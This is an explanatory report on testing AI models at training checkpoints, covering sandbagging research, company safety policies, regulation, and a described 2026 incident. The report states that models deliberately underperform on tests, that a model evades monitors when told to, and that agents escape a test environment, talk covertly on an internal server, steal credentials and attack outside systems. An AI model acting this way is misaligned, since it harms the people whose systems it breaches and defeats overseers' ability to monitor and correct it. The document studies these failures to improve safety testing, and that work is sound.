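A clean checkpoint result may only modestly lower the chance that the finished model crosses a capability threshold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 out of 100 models will cross the threshold by the time they are finished. A checkpoint test flags 10 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80. Of the 82 models it doesn't flag, 10 will still cross the threshold, so a clean result lowers the chance from 20% to about 12%.

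| | Flagged | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will cross the threshold | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Won't cross it | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

Before the test, each model has a 20% chance of crossing the threshold. A flag raises this to 10 in 18, or about 56%. A clean result lowers it only to 10 in 82, or about 12%. In general,

risk after a clean result = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

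where p is the risk before the test, s is the share of dangerous models that the test flags, and f is the share of other models that it flags by mistake.

Stronger elicitation mainly raises s. It may also raise f if the testers push so hard that harmless models start to look dangerous.

| Test | Dangerous models flagged | Other models flagged | Risk after a clean result | Risk after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
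| Weak prompting | 20% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| The test above | 50% | 10% | 12% | 56% |
| Strong elicitation | 90% | 10% | 3% | 69% |
| Strong elicitation, more false alarms | 90% | 20% | 3% | 53% |

A test on an early checkpoint may be unable to reach the 90% figure. If only 12 of the 20 dangerous models have the ability when the developer saves the checkpoint, a test that finds all 12 still misses the other 8, and the risk after a clean result is 10%. Perfect elicitation would then be barely more reassuring than the mediocre test in the example. If the developer waits until 18 of the 20 have the ability, a perfect test lowers the risk to about 3%.

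Repeating the test may not help much either. Two clean results would lower the risk to 7% if the two tests tended to miss different models, but if both rely on the same weak prompts, they will miss the same models and the second result will add almost no evidence.

How reassuring a low score is also depends on the model's risk before the test, which nobody knows precisely. If a model has a 50% chance of crossing the threshold, a low score on the original test still leaves a 36% chance. The remaining risk is therefore highest for the most capable models, because they start with the highest risk.

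### Experiments with hidden abilities

To find out how often a test misses an existing ability, researchers need models whose abilities they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues made some by fine-tuning models of about 7 billion parameters to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They measured the full ability with the password, then tried to recover it without the password, as a tester would have to.

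On programming and math problems, fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a model learns much less from a single letter than from a full written solution. A model whose ability was hidden in both programming and math could recover both after fine-tuning on examples from only one.

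When the examples came from a weaker model, performance stayed below the tested model's full ability no matter how many examples the researchers used. They noted that this weakens the conclusions of an Anthropic evaluation of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude model. Someone testing a checkpoint could easily have the same problem, because the developer's best source of examples may be its previous, weaker model.

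Without good examples, the researchers tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers. This recovered most of the programming ability, but it worked poorly on math when the model's visible answers were almost never right. It failed completely when the model's visible output was random text.

The models were probably easier to unlock than some models whose abilities were not hidden on purpose. The researchers had hidden the abilities by fine-tuning, which a little more fine-tuning can undo. In a separate experiment, tiny models whose ability had been hidden since the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. An ability that a base model has but rarely uses could be harder to bring out for the same reason.

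*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on models of this kind. According to Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, it found that both prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, but that only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Steering, which adds a fixed change to a model's internal activity, failed. (Sandbagging, in the title of the later paper, means deliberately underperforming on a test.)

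Le and colleagues got much better results by setting one component of the model's internal activity to the value it has when the model answers honestly, instead of adding a fixed amount. On eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning did, while adding random noise failed on all eleven.

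Accuracy jumped rather than rising gradually as the edit got stronger. In one model, it stayed at the low level until the edit was about 60% of the way to the honest value. A tester who tried a moderate edit and saw no improvement might have concluded there was nothing to find.

The method is limited as a test for checkpoints because it needs a few examples of the model answering honestly, which a tester may not have for an ability nobody has seen. It also failed on models trained with circuit breaking, because that safeguard undoes the edit each time the model runs. On one of the models from *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered only 44% of the hidden performance.

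### A blind test by the UK AI Security Institute

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic test, run mostly by staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. Another team had to identify the underperforming models without knowing how many there were.

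The testers first had 160 person-hours but could not train the models. They read transcripts, measured internal activity and tried many prompts, including Bible verses that should have made no difference to an honest model. They judged only one of the five models correctly. Prompting misled them because it improved some ordinary models' scores more than it improved those of one underperforming model.

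The testers then got another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune. Training on a single correct example of a task restored full performance on that task in both underperforming models, but the team found this out for one of them only after the game. That model underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises, and the testers had run out of time to train it on one. They had trained it on programming and reasoning tasks instead, which didn't improve its hacking score. Two of their five final judgments were correct.

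Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't raise any of their scores. A helpful-only model may therefore still perform below its actual ability, even though it agrees to every request.

Taylor and colleagues concluded that it may be easier to remove underperformance than to detect it. A tester who trains every model on the task doesn't need to know why the original score was low. But the experiment was small, and both underperforming models started from the same post-trained model. Their abilities may also have been easier to recover than those of a model that underperforms without being made to.

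### Would a base model underperform on purpose?

To sandbag, a model has to recognize the test, have some reason to do badly and act on that reason. The Olmo 3 base models could partly distinguish tests from ordinary use, but they almost never mentioned being tested. Heidari and colleagues also changed the models' internal activity to look more like their activity during a test. This made the finished reasoning models more likely to say they were being tested, and the effect grew with each stage of training. The link between recognizing a test and talking about it therefore seems weaker in base models.

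A model that says it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested, and other work that found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. It also reports that larger models are better at recognizing tests, so the small Olmo models may be a poor guide to the largest base models.

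Finished models are more concerning. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study of 19 alignment tests, which examine a model's tendencies, and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. This shows that they can recognize a test, but not that they deliberately do worse on it.

Post-training also gives a model more chances to learn to underperform. Taylor and colleagues suggest that this could happen by accident, for example if a developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge but only suppresses it, or trains away open refusals but leaves a hidden tendency to answer badly. A base model hasn't been through either process, so it is probably less likely than a post-trained one to underperform deliberately, although nobody has measured the difference directly.

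A base model can perform badly simply because it imitates text. If the prompt looks like a careless student's work, a careless answer is a likely continuation. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a study in which some models gave worse answers to users who described themselves as uneducated. For most base checkpoints, testers should probably worry more about this kind of failure than about deception. The distinction is less clear for models whose pretraining or mid-training data include many conversations with AI assistants.

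### Does fine-tuning reveal a skill or teach it?

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) notes that good enough examples can teach a model behavior it would not have produced on its own, so fine-tuning a copy might create the ability it is supposed to reveal. This may have happened in the UK experiment, where the password raised one model's score on the hacking exercises by 13 percentage points, while training on one example raised it by about 35. Some of that difference may be ordinary improvement on the exercises. In tic-tac-toe, models could win nearly every game just by copying the moves in the example, because the opponent always played the same way.

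If fine-tuning a copy of the checkpoint adds some ability, a high score overstates what the checkpoint itself could do and may cause a false alarm. A low score becomes more convincing, because the model failed even with extra help. The main exception is fine-tuning that damages the model, so testers should also check that the copy's general scores haven't fallen.

A high score needs more care, but researchers can measure how much the model had to learn to reach it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can give the same score before training, and that training can improve both. They propose a measure called excess description length (EDL):

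EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the i-th training example just before it trains on that example, and L is the final model's average loss on new examples. The result estimates how much useful information the model absorbed from the n examples.

Suppose a model starts by guessing on four-option questions, with a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and ends with a loss of 0.2 after 100 examples. If it already had the ability, one example might show it what to do. Its loss would then be 1.39 on the first example and 0.2 on the other 99, for an EDL of about 1.2. If it had to learn the subject instead, and its loss fell in a straight line, the EDL would be about 60. The scores before and after training would be the same in both cases.

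*Bits That Count* applied the measure to several families of models and found that revealing an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In some cases, a single example brought out much of a model's best performance. As a check on this idea, Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model a related skill, such as multiplication, reduced the information it needed for the later task by a factor of 10 to 100.

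*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reached a similar conclusion by limiting how many parameters training could change. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between pretrained and fully fine-tuned models, and training thousands or tens of thousands closed 95% of it. Changes this small can add little new knowledge, so the models must already have had most of what they needed for those tasks.

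These measurements are harder to interpret for base models, because some of the early improvement comes from learning how to format an answer. Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the answer itself to reduce this effect. Their analysis covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it can't yet show whether reinforcement learning revealed a skill or created it.

### What a credible negative result needs

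A developer who wants others to rely on a low score needs to leave a margin below the dangerous level. Suppose the capability threshold is completing 50% of a set of hacking exercises, and post-training raised the developer's last three models by 15, 20 and 30 points above their fine-tuned checkpoints. A cautious developer would treat any checkpoint score above 20% as a warning, because another 30-point gain would take the model past 50%. It might choose an even lower cutoff, because three models are a small sample and the next round of post-training may add more.

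This approach fails when every checkpoint scores zero, because no score is low enough to leave a margin. The tester then needs easier tasks that a model should master before it can do the dangerous one. *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that these tests assume the early skills appear long enough before the dangerous one for evaluators to notice and stop development. It argues that developers should state such assumptions so that regulators can examine them.

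The tester should also fine-tune a copy on tasks closely related to the dangerous one, because general training isn't enough. In the UK experiment, training on examples from other subjects left the model's hacking ability hidden. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* similarly warns about small test sets. If a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five, a model could still underperform on just one of the test tasks, so each type of dangerous task needs its own training examples.

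Training a model on human examples may not bring out its best work. Redwood Research points out that AI agents on one set of research tasks checked their scores about eight times as often as people did. Training an agent to copy how people work could therefore make it worse. Where a program can check the results, testers should also try reinforcement learning, which lets the model find its own approach.

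A report of a low score should state how much effort went into the test, including the number of attempts, computing power, tools and hours of skilled work. If a model fails 100 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be about 3%, or about 0.3% after 1,000 failures. Redwood Research suggests comparing the testers' labor and skill with those of the people who might misuse the model. A team of 100 full-time contractors may be a good stand-in for a lone terrorist, but not for everyone who would experiment with a published model.

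The testers should also show that their method can find the skill when a model has it. Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments suggest a way to do this. A developer could take a model known to have the skill, hide the skill and ask a separate team to recover it. Repeating this with different models and ways of hiding the skill would give a rough estimate of how often the method misses it. The estimate would be uncertain at first, because even if the team succeeded with all eleven models in a trial, the true failure rate could be as high as 24%.

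Finally, after a negative result, the developer should test again following any stage of training that could add the skill, and whenever better tools or post-training methods become available. Experience with an earlier model isn't a reliable guide to when to retest, because some skills emerge at partly random times. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found this by comparing existing checkpoints of small Pythia models with different random starting points.

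Retesting helps only while the developer controls every copy of the model. If someone steals the checkpoint, or the developer publishes it, other people can apply new methods to it for years, and the developer can't recall it after a worrying result. A low score therefore needs a much larger safety margin to justify publication than to justify further training on a secure system.

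## What have AI companies learned by testing during training?

In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to test their models at fixed points during training, whether or not a release was near. Both companies later replaced the fixed points with rules that depend mainly on their own forecasts and on how they use a model. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into another company's systems while OpenAI was testing it, which suggests that waiting until a release to test a model is too late.

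### From fixed points to judgment

The early promises used a measure called effective compute, the computing power that goes into training, adjusted for better methods. If a new method gets the same result with half the computation, each unit of computation counts double. OpenAI (2023) promised in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, to run tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or the company made a major algorithmic breakthrough. It would test base models with carefully tailored prompts, as well as copies fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, with no safeguards in place.

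Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from 2023, required the company to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even partway through a training run. It also required tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary on later changes to the policy, quotes the original wording.

Suppose a new model will finish pretraining with eight times the effective compute of the last model tested, and the run takes 100 days at a steady speed. A company following the doubling rule would test the model on days 25, 50 and 100. Under the fourfold rule, it would test on day 50, and the three-month rule would add a second test around day 90.

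Neither compute rule prompts much testing once post-training begins, because post-training can add little compute. By Epoch AI's figures, it raised DeepSeek-R1's total training compute by only about 22%. Anthropic's three-month rule was the only fixed interval that applied to this stage, and a lot of training can fit within three months. For example, all of Olmo 3.1's reinforcement learning took less than one month.

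In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold rule but excluded post-training from it, and let post-training improvements build up for six months before a full assessment. The commentary objected that even this wasn't firm, because Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due.

The main sections of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, contain no tests triggered by compute. Instead, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report covers its public models and any model in internal use that poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, either from automating research or from acting against the company's intentions in a high-stakes setting. If Anthropic finds such a model between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. These rules don't cover a checkpoint that nobody uses for internal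 work, or an internal model whose only new danger is its knowledge of biology.

Anthropic also withdrew its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outran its ability to control them, in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Anthropic said that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. It still promises to delay development in some cases where it has a clear lead. GovAI, an AI governance research center, says in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that admitting such limits is better than keeping promises the company wouldn't follow. But it also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

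OpenAI also dropped its fixed testing points. The testing sections of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) have no doubling rule and focus on the version the company plans to release, with the best available tools and almost no refusals. OpenAI will test a checkpoint during development only if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could cause severe harm before release. These forecasts are least reliable for agents and for skills that haven't appeared yet, and the rule gives a developer no reason to test early for a dangerous skill it doesn't expect.

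The 2025 version is stricter in other ways. It covers significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use, and it treats any single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also lowers the threshold for Critical, the highest level of cyber risk. Under the 2023 definition, a model could reach that level by exploiting previously unknown flaws in all software projects without human help, but in the 2025 version, doing so in many well-protected critical systems is enough. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

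Google DeepMind has kept its language broader. The first version of its policy, from May 2024, called for a pause if a model reached a warning level before protections were ready, but allowed other measures instead, such as more precise tests. On its *Frontier safety* page, the company promises to look for dangerous capability levels "throughout the model lifecycle". *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, a summary of the September 2025 version, describes frequent early-warning tests after pretraining or post-training, with alert levels set below the dangerous ones. The full risk assessment comes at a new model's first external release, or later if its performance improves materially. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) updated its announcement of that version to add "Tracked Capability Levels" for some less extreme risks.

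All three companies now have rules that could lead them to test a model before release, but each company decides whether a capability gain or a risk is large enough to require a test. This saves them from testing checkpoints that have barely changed, but outsiders can't easily tell when a company has missed a test. Under a doubling rule, outsiders could have checked this using a published compute figure.

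### Results from training snapshots

Companies publish many of their results in system cards, which are reports that accompany new models. Some describe tests on several snapshots, or checkpoints, of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests on several snapshots that had been through broad safety training, several helpful-only snapshots, and the version Anthropic planned to release. Anthropic ran each snapshot more than once on agent tasks. Comparing the safety-trained and helpful-only snapshots helps to show whether a model can't do a task or is refusing to do it, although neither kind of snapshot is a base model.

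Testing several snapshots also makes it less likely that a company will miss a danger because one snapshot was unusually weak. If the company judges danger by the highest score among six equally capable snapshots, and each score has a standard error of 2 points, it will overestimate their ability by about 2.5 points on average, which is acceptable in a safety test.

Safeguards can hide improvements in a model's capabilities. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests without safeguards, but that the two performed about equally with safeguards on. These were finished models, but the same could happen with a training snapshot that has already learned to refuse.

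Some snapshot tests have looked for bad tendencies rather than dangerous skills. *A safety institute advised against releasing an early version of Anthropic's Claude* (Wiggers, 2025) reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it tended to scheme and deceive. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page also lists a comparison of strategic deception, scheming and sabotage in GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, and in pre-release checkpoints. Such results are weak evidence about how dangerous the finished model's skills will be.

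The most detailed record of a change during training comes from an investigation after an incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a review of a reinforcement learning run that contributed to an internal research model called IM1. As the run went on, the model's agents increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools. They also communicated more often with agents they were supposed to work separately from. Training reinforced some of the cheating, and OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods later.

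A developer who had measured these rates at several checkpoints could have seen them rising. OpenAI found the trend only afterward, using monitors it had improved with hindsight. The trend also reflects what the model tended to do during post-training, so it doesn't show whether the base model already had the hacking skills.

### A break-in by a model still in development

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped from their isolated test environment and attacked parts of OpenAI's research network and Hugging Face's systems. One of the models, IM1, did most of this. OpenAI never planned to release IM1. Because IM1 was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a testing schedule based only on compute might not have called for new tests.

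The first signs appeared during training. On May 12, an agent left a note on an internal server that supplied software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. On May 26, an agent used the same server to reach the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of activity in late May. But when heavy agent traffic brought the server down in early July, the people leading the response didn't realize that agents had been using it as a message board. They rebuilt the server, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests.

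Agents soon found new ways to communicate and get online. By July 11 they were taking credentials from Hugging Face's servers. The first unauthorized internet access, 46 days earlier, had given OpenAI warning, but the information didn't reach the people who could have acted on it, and more frequent tests would not have fixed that.

The break-in happened while OpenAI was measuring dangerous capabilities. In the test, ExploitGym, agents must exploit flaws in software and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. Of its 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up, and some searched other companies' systems for the answers.

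A test of the highest capability levels must include tasks that current models can't solve, or it can't detect the next improvement. These tasks also give a capable agent the strongest incentive to cheat. OpenAI is now training its models to ask for clarification or stop when a task seems broken or impossible. This should make tests safer, but a model that stops early may look less capable than it is.

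Testing for the worst case can give the most accurate measure of a capability, but it can also be the most dangerous way to test, because it removes some of the model's protections. IM1 ran with reduced safeguards, as testers often want, so that refusals wouldn't hide its skills. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

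According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Anthropic later found evidence that its models, like OpenAI's, had broken into real systems during testing. Testing more checkpoints will give models more chances to escape unless the developer also improves containment and monitoring.

Monitoring would probably have helped at OpenAI, which estimates that its current system for reading models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had such monitors for many training runs but not for these tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A developer planning checkpoint tests on long agent tasks would need to set aside a similar share.

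### Would testing the final version have caught it?

A test just before release could not have prevented this incident, because the harm happened before any such test would have taken place, and IM1 had no planned release. In a comment quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argued more generally that external release is no longer the important barrier, since a capable model with bad aims can do harm during training or internal tests.

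On July 5, before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argued for reviewing training runs to catch scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals and hides them from its developer. Apollo reasons that a finished model could scheme and still pass every test if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is too hard to follow for anyone to predict what it would do in other situations. An earlier checkpoint might not yet meet both conditions, so testers could catch scheming that they might miss in the finished model.

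The developer may even help to hide the problem. If its staff notice alarming reasoning during training, they may add examples of better-looking reasoning to the training data. Each correction may be sensible, but after many of them the model may have learned to write reassuring thoughts while its aims stay the same. Apollo therefore wants reviewers to examine the training data and the developer's decisions as well as the checkpoints.

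The July incident supports Hobbhahn's point about timing much better than it supports Apollo's argument about hidden scheming. IM1's agents wrote openly about using leaked passwords and attacking outside systems, and some noted that this was probably unauthorized. OpenAI could well have found the behavior by testing the last version of IM1 in a secure, monitored environment. Apollo acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a model scheme in this sustained way outside experiments, and that it is very uncertain whether such scheming would be easier to spot during training.

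Apollo's proposal also covers only post-training and is mainly about tendencies. It supports keeping and testing checkpoints from reinforcement learning, but gives little reason to expect a base model to show the same warning signs.

### Astra: a warning before release

OpenAI's next major model, Astra, had no part in the break-in, but OpenAI was dealing with both at once. The two led to separate restrictions that are easy to confuse:

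| Date in 2026 | Astra's cyber capability | Training after the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out the Critical level, and pauses Astra work that doesn't meet new security rules | |
| August 18 | The evidence is still preliminary, and many Astra workloads remain paused | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
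| August 28 | | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| September 1 | OpenAI confirms the Critical level | OpenAI adds that the two-week pause had covered some of Astra's training |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra | |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the August 7 announcement followed a few days of internal tests, in which Astra made significant advances in agentic coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High, one level below Critical. It acted while the result was still uncertain, so it had 27 days to strengthen its protections before the release. Confirming the level took 25 days, so waiting for confirmation would have left only two days on the same timetable.

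OpenAI took the two-week pause to secure the systems in which it trains models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in, although it had made them more urgent. Fortune also reported on August 18 that OpenAI had already determined that Astra was a Critical risk, but OpenAI described the evidence as preliminary in a post that day.

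Strong test results confirmed the level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws in V8, a web browser component, that had become public between June and August. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing much less text, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

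New tests at this level are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a single unpublished flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. At those prices, a set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million. Recently published flaws are much cheaper, but they stop being useful as tests once developers train new models on text that describes them.

OpenAI didn't specify in its posts which copy of Astra it tested in early August, or what stage of training that copy had reached. The copy had probably been through some reinforcement learning, because the company was praising its work as an agent and monitoring its written reasoning during training and evaluation. The case shows that internal tests can give several weeks' warning before a release, but not that anyone could have found the capability before post-training. OpenAI's staff were also already working with the model,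 so the tests may have given no warning before it could have done harm inside the company.

For a model at the Critical level, OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for a halt to development until the company has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI instead paused only the work that fell short of new security controls, which it announced at the same time as the warning. This may satisfy the rule, since the company had by then specified some safeguards, but it also decided for itself whether they were good enough. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became this capable, but eleven days after the warning it was still planning the revision.

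OpenAI has since tightened its controls on models that only its staff use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company now encrypts Astra's checkpoints and requires new versions to pass tests of their behavior before staff can use them. Use is then restricted for a period before access widens within the company. These tests check whether the model behaves as intended, so OpenAI would still need separate tests to tell whether a new checkpoint had gained a dangerous skill.

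Low scores may also become harder to trust. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on tests without getting caught, the model could evade the company's monitors. OpenAI has largely seen this kind of evasion only when it told the model to do it, and Astra broke security rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in most of its tests. But if a later checkpoint of a model like this shows no dangerous skills, the developer can't rely on the model's written reasoning alone to tell whether it was really trying.

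## Would checkpoint reviews give regulators useful warning?

A checkpoint review can warn a regulator only if the results arrive before the model can do harm, and under current rules they often won't. The EU's code of practice calls for tests during training but leaves the timing to each company. California and New York don't require a company to test a model at any particular point in training. Three proposals in the US Congress would create a federal testing system, but their strongest requirements apply just before a company uses or releases a model.

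### What do the rules require during training?

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". As Caputo explains, regulators presume a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies can show that they meet the duties by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or by another method. The Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

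Of these rules, Measure 1.2 of the Code comes closest to requiring companies to test checkpoints. Companies that sign the Code must run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life, including during development. They can define the trigger points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access or other conditions, and must justify their choice in a safety framework they send to the EU's AI Office. A worrying result should lead to broader testing or the full risk assessment that every signatory must complete before putting a model on the market.

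Under Measure 4.2, a company may continue developing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must act before continuing. Its judgment must include a safety margin for under-elicitation and for improvements after the test. In principle, then, a bad checkpoint result can stop a training run.

Measure 1.2 also doesn't mention checkpoints or base models, and it sets no minimum number of trigger points. The lighter tests can be fully automated and don't have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations, yet they help decide whether a full evaluation happens early. A company could give a base model a multiple-choice test, get a low score and leave the full assessment until shortly before release.

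The AI Office may also learn of the results late. Companies normally include them in a report they complete before the model goes on the market, which could be months after the test. The Commission could ask for them sooner. Its power to demand information and access to models starts on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers developers once they begin to train a model on which they intend to use more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which partly answers Caputo's worry that laws based on pretraining would miss later gains. But the threshold may be too high. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier,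 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets danger thresholds, protects unreleased parameters, manages the risks of using models internally, and reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The law doesn't require tests on a schedule during training. If a company promised such tests in its framework, the state could enforce the promise, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both dropped their fixed testing points.

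California's reporting duties also mostly don't cover checkpoints. A company publishes a report when it makes a model available to outsiders. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Neither duty covers a checkpoint that nobody has put to use. The law also sets a 15-day deadline for reporting "critical safety incidents", but a high score on a test for dangerous capabilities doesn't count as one. Even the theft of a checkpoint doesn't count until it has led to injury, death or another harm the law covers.

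New York's version, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is nearly identical. The governor signed its amended form in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, and companies need the regulator's agreement to send their internal-use summaries on a different schedule. A company that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

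New York also bars large developers from developing a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement. The act requires names, addresses, owners and contacts, but nothing about the training run. However, the regulator can require more information, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the regulator's rulemaking power as broad. New York may therefore be able to ask for information about checkpoints without passing another law.

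*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three federal proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Both would rely on independent organizations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use.

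The comparison doesn't mention a schedule for testing models during training in any of the three. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to needing one, because it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. To enforce such a limit, officials would probably have to measure a model's capabilities more than once before it was finished.

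| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | When companies must test or report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In force for companies that sign it | Light tests at trigger points they choose, and a full assessment before the model goes on the market |
| California's SB 53 | In force | A public report at release, and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Much the same as California, plus a disclosure statement before development |
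| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Under an evaluation system set up by a new regulator |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Before release, to get approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Before internal or external use, with possible limits on the growth of capabilities |

### How many days of warning?

In a hypothetical case, a developer spends 90 days on pretraining and then 60 on post-training, and a thorough test takes 10 days. If a dangerous skill becomes visible on day 45 and testing starts at once, the result arrives on day 55, 95 days before training ends. If the skill becomes visible on day 130, the result arrives on day 140, leaving only 10 days.

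In general,

lead time = H − (A + W + T)

where A is the day the skill appears, W is the wait until the next test, T is the length of the test and H is the first day the skill could do harm. If staff start using the model on day 110, before training has ended, H is day 110 for the early skill and day 130 for the late one, which can't do harm before it exists.

| Situation | Skill appears on day 45 | Skill appears on day 130 |
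|---|---|---|
| Tested at once, no use before day 150 | 95 days | 10 days |
| Tested at once, internal use from day 110 | 55 days | −10 days |
| Tests start every 30 days, no use before day 150 | 80 days | −10 days |
| Tests start every 30 days, internal use from day 110 | 40 days | −30 days |

A negative number means the result arrives after the skill could already have done harm. Monthly tests work fairly well for the early skill but are useless for the late one, because the first test that could find the late skill starts on the day training ends. A company with a fixed number of tests should therefore run more of them during post-training than pretraining.

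These are the company's lead times, and a regulator's could be much shorter. If the company reported its day-55 result three months later, the regulator would get it around day 145, and the day-140 result might arrive around day 230. A law meant to give regulators early warning needs a deadline for reporting worrying results to them, whatever the schedule for routine reports.

A company can gain time by setting its alert threshold below the dangerous level. If the model reaches that threshold on day 105, the result arrives on day 115, 15 days before the skill appears and 35 days before training ends. The lower threshold also causes more false alarms, since some models that reach it will never reach the dangerous level.

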